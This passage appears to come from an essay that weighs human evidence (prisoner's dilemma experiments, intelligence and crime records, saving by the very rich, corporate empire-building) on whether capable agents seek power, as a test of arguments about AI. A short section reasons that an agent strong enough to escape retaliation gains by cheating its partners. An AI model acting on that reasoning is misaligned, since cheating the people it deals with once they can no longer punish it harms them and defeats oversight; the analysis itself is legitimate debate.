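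There were also far too few top jobs. If all 18,000 had wanted to run one of the largest firms, more than 99% would still have missed out. That most brilliant people don't reach the top is therefore poor evidence that they don't want power. Records of who applied for promotion, who turned it down and who never tried would be better evidence.

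## Intelligence, cooperation and crime

Someone who wants money or public office can get it with other people's help, or by cheating or using force. Thorstad distinguishes the two by noting that he wants his salary but would not rob a bank. More intelligent people tend to cooperate more and be less violent. This might be because they are kinder, or because they see more clearly that cooperation benefits them. If kindness is the reason, they would be more likely to keep cooperating when they could cheat safely.

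### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets a payoff *R* if both cooperate and a lower payoff *P* if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T*, the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets *S*, the lowest. In a single round, each player gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs will both cheat and get *P* instead of *R*.

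Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* that the same two people play again, and that each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A player who cheats now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for an expected total of

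*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation pays at least as well if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the experiment described below, *T* = 50, *R* = 48, *P* = 25 and *S* = 12. The threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = .08, so cooperating can earn as many points as cheating even if the chance of another round is only 8%. When that chance is 75%, a game lasts four rounds on average, so two cooperators can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each, while someone who cheats in the first round can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

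*S* matters to a player who doesn't trust the other, even though it isn't in the formula. Suppose some players always cheat and the rest cooperate until somebody cheats them. With a 75% chance of another round, a player does better by starting out cooperatively if at least 16% of the others do the same. With a 50% chance, the threshold rises to 38%. So cooperation can fail even where everyone would gain from it.

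### Students sorted by test score

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate more. University students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play repeated games. Those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another, and almost none of them guessed why they had been split up. They played anonymously for 45 minutes. After each round, they had a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner; otherwise the game ended and they got a new partner.

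The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. The lower scorers lost money as a result. Proto and colleagues estimate that by the end, 44% of the lower scorers always cheated, which earned them about 29 points a round. Cooperating until cheated would have earned about 36 against the same opponents.

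They attribute most of the gap to errors in carrying out a strategy. A player may know that cooperation pays but still take the two extra points. They compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it, which is more common among people with lower test scores. Cheating right after both players had cooperated was rare, at about 2.5% of choices, but lower scorers did it more. Even rare lapses matter because the partner usually retaliates. A pair has a 94% chance of getting through three more rounds without a lapse if each player lapses 1% of the time, but only a 74% chance if each lapses 5% of the time.

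Calling these choices errors assumes that the players only wanted to earn as much as possible. A student who was bored, or who enjoyed beating a partner, might have made the same choices on purpose.

Results from other games support the explanation, though. In the stag hunt, two players get 48 points each if both hunt a stag, while hunting a hare brings 25 whatever the other does. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, and the two groups did equally well. They also earned about the same in a game where the fair solution is to take turns getting the better payoff, although the higher scorers took turns more often. The groups differed again in a game where a compromise gave each player 48 but either could get 52 by breaking it. So ability clearly affected cooperation only where a player could gain now but lose more later.

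Proto and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which the economist Garett Jones compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at different universities. Cooperation was 5 to 8% higher for every 100 points in the university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Universities differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are and how well they know each other, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts students from the same university by intelligence. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel looked at individual pairs. Pairs with a higher average score on a reasoning test were more likely to both cooperate, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

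### Kinder, or better at seeing what pays?

Much of the students' behavior suggests calculation. The higher scorers were no more cooperative than the lower scorers in the first round, and no more likely to say afterwards that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one of the four higher-scoring sessions. Cooperation could still have been worthwhile, since 50% is far above the 8% chance needed to sustain it, but it was riskier. By the end, about 40% of the higher scorers' strategies were cooperative, close to the 38% at which players earn as much by cooperating as by always cheating.

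Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, seems to affect cooperation mainly at the start. Students who scored high on it cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of this lead disappeared with experience, while the effect of intelligence grew.

Proto and colleagues found no sign that higher scorers used their advantage against weaker partners in sessions that mixed the two groups. Cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged. Lower scorers were better off in these mixed sessions, perhaps because higher scorers reliably punished cheating and so taught them that it was unprofitable.

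But players in those sessions didn't know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players both scores, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. They may have been sensibly cautious about partners who might lapse. Caution is a less convincing explanation for one version of the turn-taking game, where higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they liked best, apparently because they knew they were the stronger side.

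One-shot games are a better test of kindness, because a player who cheats never meets the partner again. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) studied about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The drivers played in pairs, and each had $5. The first driver could send all of it or nothing to the second, who could send back anything from $0 to $5. The researchers doubled whatever either driver sent. If the second driver received $10, he could keep it along with his own $5, and the first would never find out who he was.

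More intelligent drivers sent back slightly more after receiving money (*r* = .09) and less after receiving nothing (*r* = -.17). The first result counts against the view that able people are honest only when they benefit, since these drivers gave up money and got nothing in return. But ability explains less than 1% of the variation in how much they sent back. Its link with withholding money from someone who had sent none was about twice as strong, so ability was tied more to reciprocity than to general kindness. The drivers may also have been following a habit that benefits them in ordinary life, where they do meet people again.

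Results from other one-shot experiments conflict. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner’s dilemma game* argues that this is because more intelligent people are more likely to understand that the situation is anonymous and that cheating has no consequences. But according to *Angels and Demons*, Corgnet and colleagues found that more reflective students were less likely than intuitive ones to have either egalitarian or spiteful motives, and called them mildly altruistic. Spiteful people harm others even when they gain nothing by it, so being less spiteful is consistent with both kindness and self-interest.

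The drivers' choices suggest another way ability could make people honest without making them kinder. Abler drivers were more willing to wait for a larger payment, and patience makes future rounds count for more. A supplier might make $100,000 by cheating a customer this year, $60,000 a year by dealing honestly, or $40,000 a year once the customer no longer trusts him. Honesty pays if next year counts for at least (100 − 60)/(100 − 40), or about .67, as much as this year. If there is an 80% chance that the customer will still be in business next year, and the supplier values next year's money at 90% of this year's, next year counts for .8 × .9 = .72, and he does better by being honest even if he doesn't care about the customer. If he values next year's money at only 80% of this year's, next year counts for .64, and he does better by cheating.

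### Violent crime and brothers

The largest studies of intelligence and crime use Nordic military and court records. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. They compared the men's scores on the military's nine-point ability test, taken at about 18, with their convictions up to 2009 for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and homicide, excluding sexual offenses.

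Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 on the test and those with one averaged 3.8, a gap equivalent to about 10 IQ points. Conviction rates fell as ability rose across the whole range, so men with very low scores don't account for all of the pattern.

Frisell and colleagues express the link as a coefficient of -.19 per point on the test. If 6% of men with an IQ of 100 had a violent conviction, that coefficient would imply a little under 3% at an IQ of 115. Adjusting for family income, growing up with a single mother and town size hardly changes the coefficient.

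Comparing brothers changes the coefficient more. It is -.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, -.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and -.10 for full brothers. At -.10, 15 more IQ points would lower the 6% to about 4%.

Part of this drop is an artifact. Because brothers tend to have similar scores, random error makes up a larger share of the difference between them than of the difference between strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the variation in scores were error, the coefficient for full brothers would shrink to -.14 even if family background had no effect. It shrinks further, to -.10, so family background probably explains some of the link too. The researchers conclude that most of the link is not due to childhood environment, but they can't separate ability from traits such as impulsiveness, which brothers share about as much as they share ability.

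Finnish records show much the same pattern. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) found that offending fell in a mostly straight line as intelligence rose. The study covered more than 20,000 men, nearly all those born in Finland in 1987 (Stewart-Williams, *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*).

Convictions count only the people who get caught. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the link, because less able offenders may be easier to identify, worse at lying and less able to defend themselves in court. Asking people about their own offenses avoids this problem. Among 257 San Diego students in research summarized in *Intelligence and Crime*, IQ correlated at -.08 with the minor offenses they admitted to and -.16 with the serious ones. The same article gives correlations of about -.20 to -.25 between IQ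 and officially recorded crime in another group. The weaker correlations for admitted offenses are roughly what we would expect if clever offenders were caught less often, though the groups aren't directly comparable and some people lie in surveys. Detection can't easily explain the whole link, since it also appears in the offenses people admit to.

A lower rate of violence among intelligent people doesn't show that they have kinder motives either. Robbery pays badly compared with most skilled jobs, and an engineer has more to lose by going to prison than someone without a job.

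### Fraud and the very clever

Studying violent crime is also a poor way to find clever people who cheat. A bookkeeper can steal more with a false invoice than most robbers get with a knife, and the theft may go unnoticed for years. Frisell and colleagues did not count fraud. Court records would not measure it well, because they miss undiscovered frauds, which are the ones we would expect from the ablest offenders.

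In *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) describes one of the few surveys of offending among very intelligent adults. He asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, and 756 others with an average of 115, whether they had committed any of 72 offenses, from abusing work privileges to homicide. The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offenses. The share who admitted at least one white-collar offense also rose by about three percentage points for every 10 IQ points, from roughly half of those with IQs near 100 to nearly four-fifths of those with the highest IQs.

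These figures are weak evidence that genius leads to crime. Oleson recruited his high-IQ group from a society for the top 0.1%, elite universities and prisons, while the comparison group was made up of distance-learning students and included no prisoners. He surveyed the two groups seven years apart and estimated some people's IQs from their education or occupation. His white-collar offenses range from manipulating accounts to copying copyrighted material, which many otherwise honest people have done. Able people are also more likely to get jobs in which they handle money, which gives them more chances to misuse it. Comparing people who do the same job would remove some of this difference in opportunity.

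His interviews are more useful as examples of how clever people reason about crime. One man quoted in Oleson's *High-IQ Crime* had lost his job at a management consultancy. At 43, with no criminal record and no criminal friends to advise him, he carried out what he called a feasibility study and started robbing banks. The police caught him at the third, which he found "extremely annoying" because he had already decided to stop after it. Another respondent, from the high-IQ society, thought that some very intelligent people disregard laws because they see the hypocrisy of those who make and enforce them. Neither man is typical, but both show that intelligence doesn't guarantee respect for rules.

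### If nobody can punish the cheater

The experiments and the crime records suggest that intelligent people tend to keep the rules more than others do where somebody enforces them and where relationships last. The evidence on how they behave without those conditions is thin and mixed.

This may reassure the sceptics. Pinker has suggested that a society that gets smarter may also become more cooperative. If foresight makes cheating less attractive, a machine that deals with the same people every day should recognise the advantage of honesty at least as clearly as they do. The near-zero correlations between cognitive ability and the dark traits also support the sceptics.

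Someone who shares Bostrom's worry would reply that this kind of honesty depends on the other side's ability to retaliate, and the threshold formula shows how much. *P*, what the cheater gets once his partner starts to punish him, was 25 with the students' payoffs. If the partner could push him down only to 47, the threshold would rise from 8% to 67%. If punishment left him with 48 or more, he would do better to cheat however likely another round was, because he would do at least as well afterwards as if he had stayed honest. An agent could reach that point without being all-powerful, as long as it was strong enough that upsetting its partners left it no worse off than cooperating would.

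The truck drivers are the best evidence against this reply, since nobody could punish the second driver and the more able drivers still sent back a little more. As Thorstad points out about the bank, people have consciences and habits as well as interests. But the drivers had grown up among people who could punish them, and none of them could gain more than $5 by keeping everything.

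## Do the very rich go on seeking wealth?

Someone who wants money only to live comfortably has no reason to seek more once she can afford to. But if money helps with almost any goal, as Bostrom argues, she still has a reason to seek more, and only the effort or risk should stop her. Most people say that a limited sum would be enough, and lottery winners work a little less. The very rich mostly keep getting richer, but this is weak evidence of what they want, because a large fortune grows without effort from its owner.

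### A fortune that grows by itself

Suppose a woman owns $10 billion, earns 6% a year on it after tax and spends $50 million a year. In the first year the fortune earns $600 million, so she ends the year $550 million richer. If *r* is the return, *s* is what she spends each year and *W*₀ is what she starts with, then after *t* years she has

*s*/*r* + (*W*₀ − *s*/*r*)(1 + *r*)^*t*.

With these numbers, the fortune doubles in about 13 years without her doing anything. Part of the growth is inflation. If prices and her spending both rise by 2% a year, its purchasing power takes about 20 years to double.

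Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, made a similar calculation for Bill Gates, who was then worth about $40 billion. At a 10% return, Gates would have had to spend more than $10 million a day to stop getting richer. Buying houses, paintings or sports teams wouldn't have counted as spending, because he would still have owned them.

A fortune still grows if its owner gives away less than it earns. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks billionaires to promise more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The table shows what happens to the $10 billion over 20 years at a 6% return, before inflation.

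| Spent and given away each year | Fortune after 20 years |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $30.2 billion |
| $350 million | $19.2 billion |
| $600 million | $10 billion |
| $740 million | $4.9 billion |

A signer who spends $50 million and gives away $300 million a year has given $6 billion after 20 years, but she is almost twice as rich as when she started. Her growing fortune doesn't show that she is seeking wealth or that she will break her promise, which she can still keep in her will. Better evidence that she seeks wealth would be something she did to gain or keep money, such as starting another company or fighting a tax bill.

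### How much the rich save

Economists disagree about whether rich people save a larger share of their income, partly because they treat this kind of growth differently. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) used a survey that recorded what American households owned in 1983 and again in 1989, and counted any increase in wealth as saving. Among households headed by someone in their forties, the median saving rate was 1% of income in the lowest-earning fifth, 24% in the highest-earning fifth and 51% in the top 1%. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

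Some of that saving was only a rise in the price of things people already owned. In a second survey, Dynan and colleagues could exclude gains on houses and investments, and the saving rate still rose with income, from 1% in the lowest fifth to 14% in the highest. Because a good year can raise both someone's income and their saving, they also used signs of lasting income, such as education and earnings in other years, and the pattern held.

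Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, had much better data. Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its tax records list what every household owns. They ranked households by wealth rather than income, using data from 2005 to 2015. When capital gains were excluded, households with positive wealth saved about 7% of their income, almost regardless of how rich they were. When gains were included, the saving rate rose from about zero for households with no wealth to 35% for the richest 1%.

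Fagereng and colleagues explain the gap with two people who each earn $100,000 and save $10,000 of it. One owns nothing else. The other has $1 million in assets, which rise in value by 2%, or $20,000. If she doesn't sell any, she has saved $30,000 out of a total income of $120,000, or 25%, compared with 10% for the first person. They call keeping assets as they rise in value "saving by holding".

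On this evidence, rich Norwegians don't try especially hard to add to their wealth. But a flat saving rate doesn't mean they have all the wealth they want. A household that saves 7% of a $5 million income puts away $350,000 a year, a hundred times as much as one that saves 7% of $50,000, and someone who had enough could save nothing. Owners may also choose to keep their shares because they want to own more, though they may just be busy or put off by the trouble of selling.

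American data suggest that capital gains explain only part of the wealth at the top. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* compares what households owned in 2022 with what they had earned over their lives. Without capital gains, the ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings is flat across most of the range but still higher in the top tenth.

### What the money is for

In the standard economic model, people save while they work and spend the money when they are old. Carroll found that the richest 1% of American households owned far more than this model predicts, even when he assumed they were unusually patient. Their wealth also didn't noticeably fall after 65.

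Saving for their children can't fully explain why the very rich hold on to their money, though some parents surely do save for their heirs. Among people who died in 1982 leaving estates large enough to be taxed, those without children had about as much on average as those with children. In a 1992 survey, only 4% of the richest 1% put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons to save. And when researchers spent three hours discussing saving with eight wealthy people, none mentioned it as a reason.

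Carroll considers several other motives, often quoting rich people. Some love wealth for itself. Some treat it as a score, like the oil magnate H. L. Hunt, who said that "it's the game that matters". Others want status, or money to give away. The railroad owner Cornelius Vanderbilt was concerned with power, and warned that if you give away the surplus money, "you give away the control". This motive applies especially to business owners, because a founder who sells shares to pay for a yacht also sells votes. He may keep the shares to go on running the company.

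These people differ in whether they want power as an end or as a means. Vanderbilt may have enjoyed control, while a donor may want money to endow a university. But Carroll argues that all these motives lead to much the same saving, so we can't infer people's motives from how much they save.

His model also shows that nobody has to be very greedy to accumulate a fortune. It assumes that people get satisfaction from spending money and from owning it, and that the appeal of spending another dollar fades faster. In his worked version, someone with lifetime resources *w* spends the amount *c* that satisfies

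*c*² + *c* = *w* + 1,

unless that is more than she has. Someone with 1 unit spends it all. With 5 units she spends 2 and keeps 60%, and with 109 units she spends 10 and keeps 91%. Her tastes are the same in all three cases. She keeps more because she is running out of things to buy, so even a mild liking for ownership is enough.

Carroll acknowledges that an economist can explain any behavior by inventing a taste for it, so he also relies on the quotations. These are not a fair sample, because historians record what tycoons say about money and seldom interview people who sold their business and retired.

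### Lottery winners

A lottery makes people richer whether or not they are ambitious, so it shows how money affects people who didn't get rich by seeking wealth. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared about 200,000 Swedish players, matching people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 5.5% of the sample average. Winners worked 1.3 hours less a week, and the share with a job fell by about two percentage points. Earnings were still lower ten years later.

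Americans cut back on work more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of about 90,000 people who had won at least $30,000 in lotteries. The winners' wages fell by about 11%. For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned $2.30 less a year. The drop was $1.30 for the quarter with the lowest incomes before the win and $3.10 for the quarter with the highest. This doesn't necessarily mean that high earners are less driven, since they lose more pay for each day off.

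Golosov and colleagues also found that winners saved most of the money for later years. They cut back on work but held on to their winnings, which takes almost no effort. Few used the money to build businesses. In Sweden, at least, income from self-employment fell after a win, although a windfall would have made it easier to start a business.

Both results fit the idea that people partly lose interest in earning as they get richer. But the prizes were too small to show at what level of wealth people lose interest entirely. Half of the American winners gained less than about $44,000 after tax, far too little to satisfy most people's ordinary wants.

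### How much would be enough?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made them the richest person in the world at the time, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Less than a quarter of people overall chose $100 billion, though the share ranged from 8% to 39% depending on the country.

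These answers fit poorly with the view that everyone wants power as a means to other goals. Most of those surveyed turned down far more than the billion-dollar check that Carlsmith imagines someone crossing the street to collect, though they only had to tick a box. Someone who cared about malaria or her home town could have done an enormous amount for either with $100 billion.

The question's wording may explain much of this. People were describing an ideal life, and being the richest person on earth brings bodyguards, lawsuits and begging letters. Someone could picture a happy life on $5 million and still accept a billion-dollar inheritance. Asking how much people would accept, with the right to give it all away, would test Carlsmith's claim better.

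People who wanted as much as possible tended to be younger, live in cities, and put more value on power, success and independence. This fits LeCun and Pinker's view that such wishes depend on temperament.

Some economists objected that older American surveys had already shown that people's wants are insatiable, with new wants replacing old ones as incomes rose. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno replied that this conclusion came from highly selective parts of the data, and they reanalyzed all 16 years of it.

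People who have never been rich may wrongly predict how much they would want if they were. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) surveyed rich people in 17 countries for *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. In one sample, 2,026 people worth at least $1 million rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who gave less than 10 then said how much more wealth they would need to raise their score by a point. The most common answer, at 37%, was that no increase would raise it, while 18% said they would need 50% more and 22% said twice as much.

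The 37% may be content with what they have, or they may think money can't make them happier. But the other answers hardly depended on how rich people already were, so they show no sign that wealth satisfies the desire for more. Those with more than $10 million were about as likely to say they needed to double their wealth as those with less than $2 million. For the richer group, that meant at least another $10 million.

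They were probably too optimistic. Average happiness differed by only about 0.3 points between the wealth groups, and people with $5–10 million were no happier than those with $1–2 million. So some millionaires may go on seeking wealth because they overestimate what it will do for them, rather than because they like power or have a sound plan for reaching other goals.

### Selection: who becomes very rich

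*Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues) found that affluent Dutch people spent as much time working as the general population, even though people work less after winning the lottery. One explanation is that people who like working, or are never satisfied, are more likely to get rich in the first place. The rich may also have more interesting and better-paid jobs to give up.

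Selection of this kind can be strong. If 1,000 founders each owned a company worth $10 million, 800 might sell and live on the money while the other 200 carried on. If 5% of those 200 eventually made a billion dollars, there would be ten billionaires, none of whom had thought $10 million was enough. A journalist who interviewed all ten could easily conclude that founders never stop seeking wealth, even though 800 of the 1,000 had stopped.

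In a milder version, some contented people become billionaires by luck. If a fifth of people are never satisfied, and they are ten times as likely as others to make a billion, they will be 71% of billionaires. Carnegie would be one of the people who are never satisfied, at least for much of his life. He promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth and then carried on, though he later gave away more than 90% of his fortune.

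A rival explanation is that the richest people got better returns. Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2018) used records of the assets and income of every Swedish resident and found that the recent rise in the top wealth shares came mainly from differences in returns rather than in saving. Similarly, Van Langenhove found that capital gains make up most of the saving of the wealthy in the United States.

The two explanations, ambition and luck, overlap. A founder whose stake grows from $10 million to $1 billion has had a very high return, but only because he didn't sell at $10 million. Wealth records don't show whether he held on because he wanted more or because he never got round to selling. Researchers could separate ambition from luck by surveying young people about how much money would be enough and then following them for 40 years.

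Heirs are a useful comparison because they didn't pass through this filter. Donnelly and colleagues cite research showing that people who receive a large inheritance are less likely to keep working. So some people stop when they are comfortable, as LeCun and Pinker would expect. But this also fits Bostrom's view, because a job takes effort.

### What an unsatisfied minority can end up owning

Even if most people can be satisfied with the wealth they have, those who can't may end up with most of it. Suppose 100 people have $1 million each and earn 5% a year after inflation. Eighty of them spend all their returns, while 20 live on their wages and reinvest everything. The 20 start with 20% of the group's wealth and have 74% after 50 years and 97% after a century, without taking anything from the other 80. If surveyed, four out of five people in the group would still say they had as much as they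 wanted.

Real fortunes seldom grow undisturbed for a century. Owners die, governments tax the money, and heirs divide or spend it. Carroll notes that at least 11 households with descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817, were among the 400 richest in America in 1995. But apparently none of the 400 traced their wealth to Robert Morris, reputedly the richest American at the time of the Revolution.

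## Do firms with spare cash expand for the sake of size?

The managers of a large company mostly invest other people's money, so they lose little if an expansion fails, unlike a billionaire who reinvests her own fortune. Economists call it empire-building when managers expand a firm beyond the size that serves its owners. Firms with spare cash sometimes make acquisitions that leave their own shareholders poorer, but it is less clear that managers do this because they like running a bigger company.

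### What a manager gains from growth

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined agency costs, roughly the losses owners bear because somebody else runs their business. These losses can be large when managers own little of the firm. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company.

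The economists William Baumol (1959) and Robin Marris (1964) proposed models in which managers care about the size of their firm. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen 1986) points out that growth puts more resources under a manager's control, and managers' pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also tend to reward middle managers with promotions rather than bonuses, and a growing firm has more posts to promote them to. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* says that a bigger company gets more media attention. It may also be harder to take over, which makes the manager's job safer.

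Managers may want power as an end, because they enjoy commanding 50,000 people, or as a means to a raise or a safe job. Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson, who studied 12 large companies and concluded that their managers were trying to maximize the cash, credit and other purchasing power they could use for "strategic purposes", rather than the value of the firm. That is close to Bostrom's idea of resources that are useful for almost any goal.

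### Jensen's argument

Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a firm has $100 million left over, and its managers put it into a business that will return $6 million a year forever. The owners could earn 10% elsewhere at the same risk. They would need to invest only $60 million elsewhere to get $6 million a year, so the new business is worth

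$6 million / 0.10 = $60 million.

The managers have destroyed $40 million of the owners' wealth, but the firm is bigger. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares loses $400,000. If running a bigger firm brings her an extra $200,000 a year, she is better off within three years.

Heavy spending alone does not show that a firm is empire-building. A technology company that puts $50 billion into data centers serves its owners well if the data centers earn more than the owners could get by investing the money elsewhere, but it may take years to find out whether they do.

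The argument goes as follows:

1. Managers gain from growth even when owners don't.
2. Competition limits waste in most businesses, because a wasteful firm can't match its rivals' prices. Investors limit it too, since they examine a firm's plans before giving it more money.
3. Neither limit works well on a firm that makes large profits in a business with little competition and pays for its projects itself.
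4. If such a firm has few good projects left, its managers will tend to spend the cash on bad ones instead of giving it to the owners.

Jensen's remedy is debt. Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but lenders who aren't paid their interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court. If a firm with $100 million a year in free cash flow borrows $800 million at 9% and gives the money to its shareholders, it owes $72 million a year in interest, which leaves its managers only $28 million to waste. Too much debt has dangers, including bankruptcy, and the remedy doesn't suit a growing firm with good projects and no spare cash.

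Share prices fit this account. Jensen reports that prices rose about 22% over two days when firms replaced ordinary shares with debt, and fell about 10% when they did the reverse. Part of the rise could be because interest is tax-deductible, but prices also rose after some exchanges that did not affect tax.

### Oil companies with too much money

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and consumption then fell. The industry had more reserves and refineries than it needed, but it was also making a lot of money. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for 200 leading American firms.

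The companies kept looking for oil instead of shrinking. Estimates of their returns ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent on exploration and development. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen ranks these purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he partly blames bad luck.

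Investors seem to have doubted the value of oil companies' exploration spending at the time, so the case that it was wasteful doesn't rest only on the later fall in prices. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and rise when it announced less. In other industries, shares tended to rise when firms announced more investment.

Takeovers and the threat of them eventually forced the firms to make cuts. Three mergers brought shareholders more than $17 billion. Jensen explains that people inside the firms had resisted cutbacks because canceling projects threatened their careers. A geologist who argues for one more well may just want to keep her job, so thousands of employees who don't want power can keep a firm too large.

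In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient. If so, managers today may have less freedom to waste money than the oil companies' managers had. Mature firms that pay out cash to shareholders also dominate public stock markets in value and earnings, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025).

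### Eleven firms that won in court

The market changes that made oil companies rich also changed which projects were worth building. A better test would use firms that received money without any change in their investment opportunities. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, found such cases among companies that had won or settled lawsuits. They started with 110 companies and kept 11 whose awards were large and mostly concerned past events or discontinued products. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equaled 22% of the firm's assets.

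These firms had little reason to expand. The median firm's market value was only 52% of the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors expected poor returns from putting more money into it. The table shows what happened over roughly the next three years.

| Use of the money | Median share of the award |
|---|---|
| Buying other businesses | 101% |
| Buying back shares | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
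| Extra investment in existing operations | 6% |
| Higher dividends | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% partly because each is a separate median and partly because most firms borrowed more after winning. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. Pennzoil started a filtration business and gave it up two years later at a large loss. After three years the median firm was worth $31 million less than if it had invested the money at 10%.

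Blanchard and colleagues conclude that managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. The buybacks support this, because most of them removed large outside shareholders who could have challenged the managers. The closures support it too, since a manager who cared only about size would hardly shut down about two-thirds of the firm's assets, as UNC Resources did. The three firms that made no significant acquisitions soon became part of other companies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that holding on to cash makes a takeover more likely, so even managers who would rather not waste money have a reason to spend it.

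This is some of the best evidence that people seek power as a means to something else, in this case keeping their jobs. But 11 firms is a tiny sample, and most of them were barely profitable or losing money. Managers of a healthy firm might have been less worried about survival.

### Cash-rich buyers and billion-dollar losses

Larger studies look at how share prices move when a firm announces that it is buying another. *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) examined 487 acquisitions between 1977 and 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely to try to buy others, especially in unrelated industries. When they did, they lost seven cents of value for every dollar they held beyond what they needed. Operating profits also declined abnormally after these mergers, so investors' pessimism seems to have been justified.

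Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, repeated the test on 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015. They too found that share prices reacted worse when the buyer had more cash, but only if it paid at least partly in its own shares. The link was clear only when the buyer paid entirely in shares. In those all-share deals, a buyer with 10 percentage points more of its assets in cash had a return about 0.6 points lower. Among buyers that paid in cash, the amount of cash they held made almost no difference.

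This fits poorly with Jensen's theory, which gives no reason why spare cash should matter only when the firm doesn't spend it. Lie and Liu also found that cash-rich firms were no more likely than other firms to make acquisitions, and that their operating performance improved more afterward. Lie and Liu think investors take payment in shares as a sign that the shares are overpriced, particularly if the buyer could have paid cash.

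Paying for a merger with overpriced shares can benefit the buyer's owners. If a firm's shares sell for $100 but are worth $60, it can buy a $1 billion business with shares worth only $600 million. Savor and Lu (2009), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, tested this with mergers that fell through for outside reasons. Among firms that had planned to pay in shares, those whose deals failed did worse than those whose deals succeeded. A fall in the share price when a merger is announced is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of empire-building.

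*Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) reports that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around acquisition announcements from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. A small number of deals caused this loss. Of the 4,136 acquisitions, 87 lost shareholders more than $1 billion each, for a total of $397 billion. The rest gained them $157 billion overall, and the average deal slightly raised the buyer's share price.

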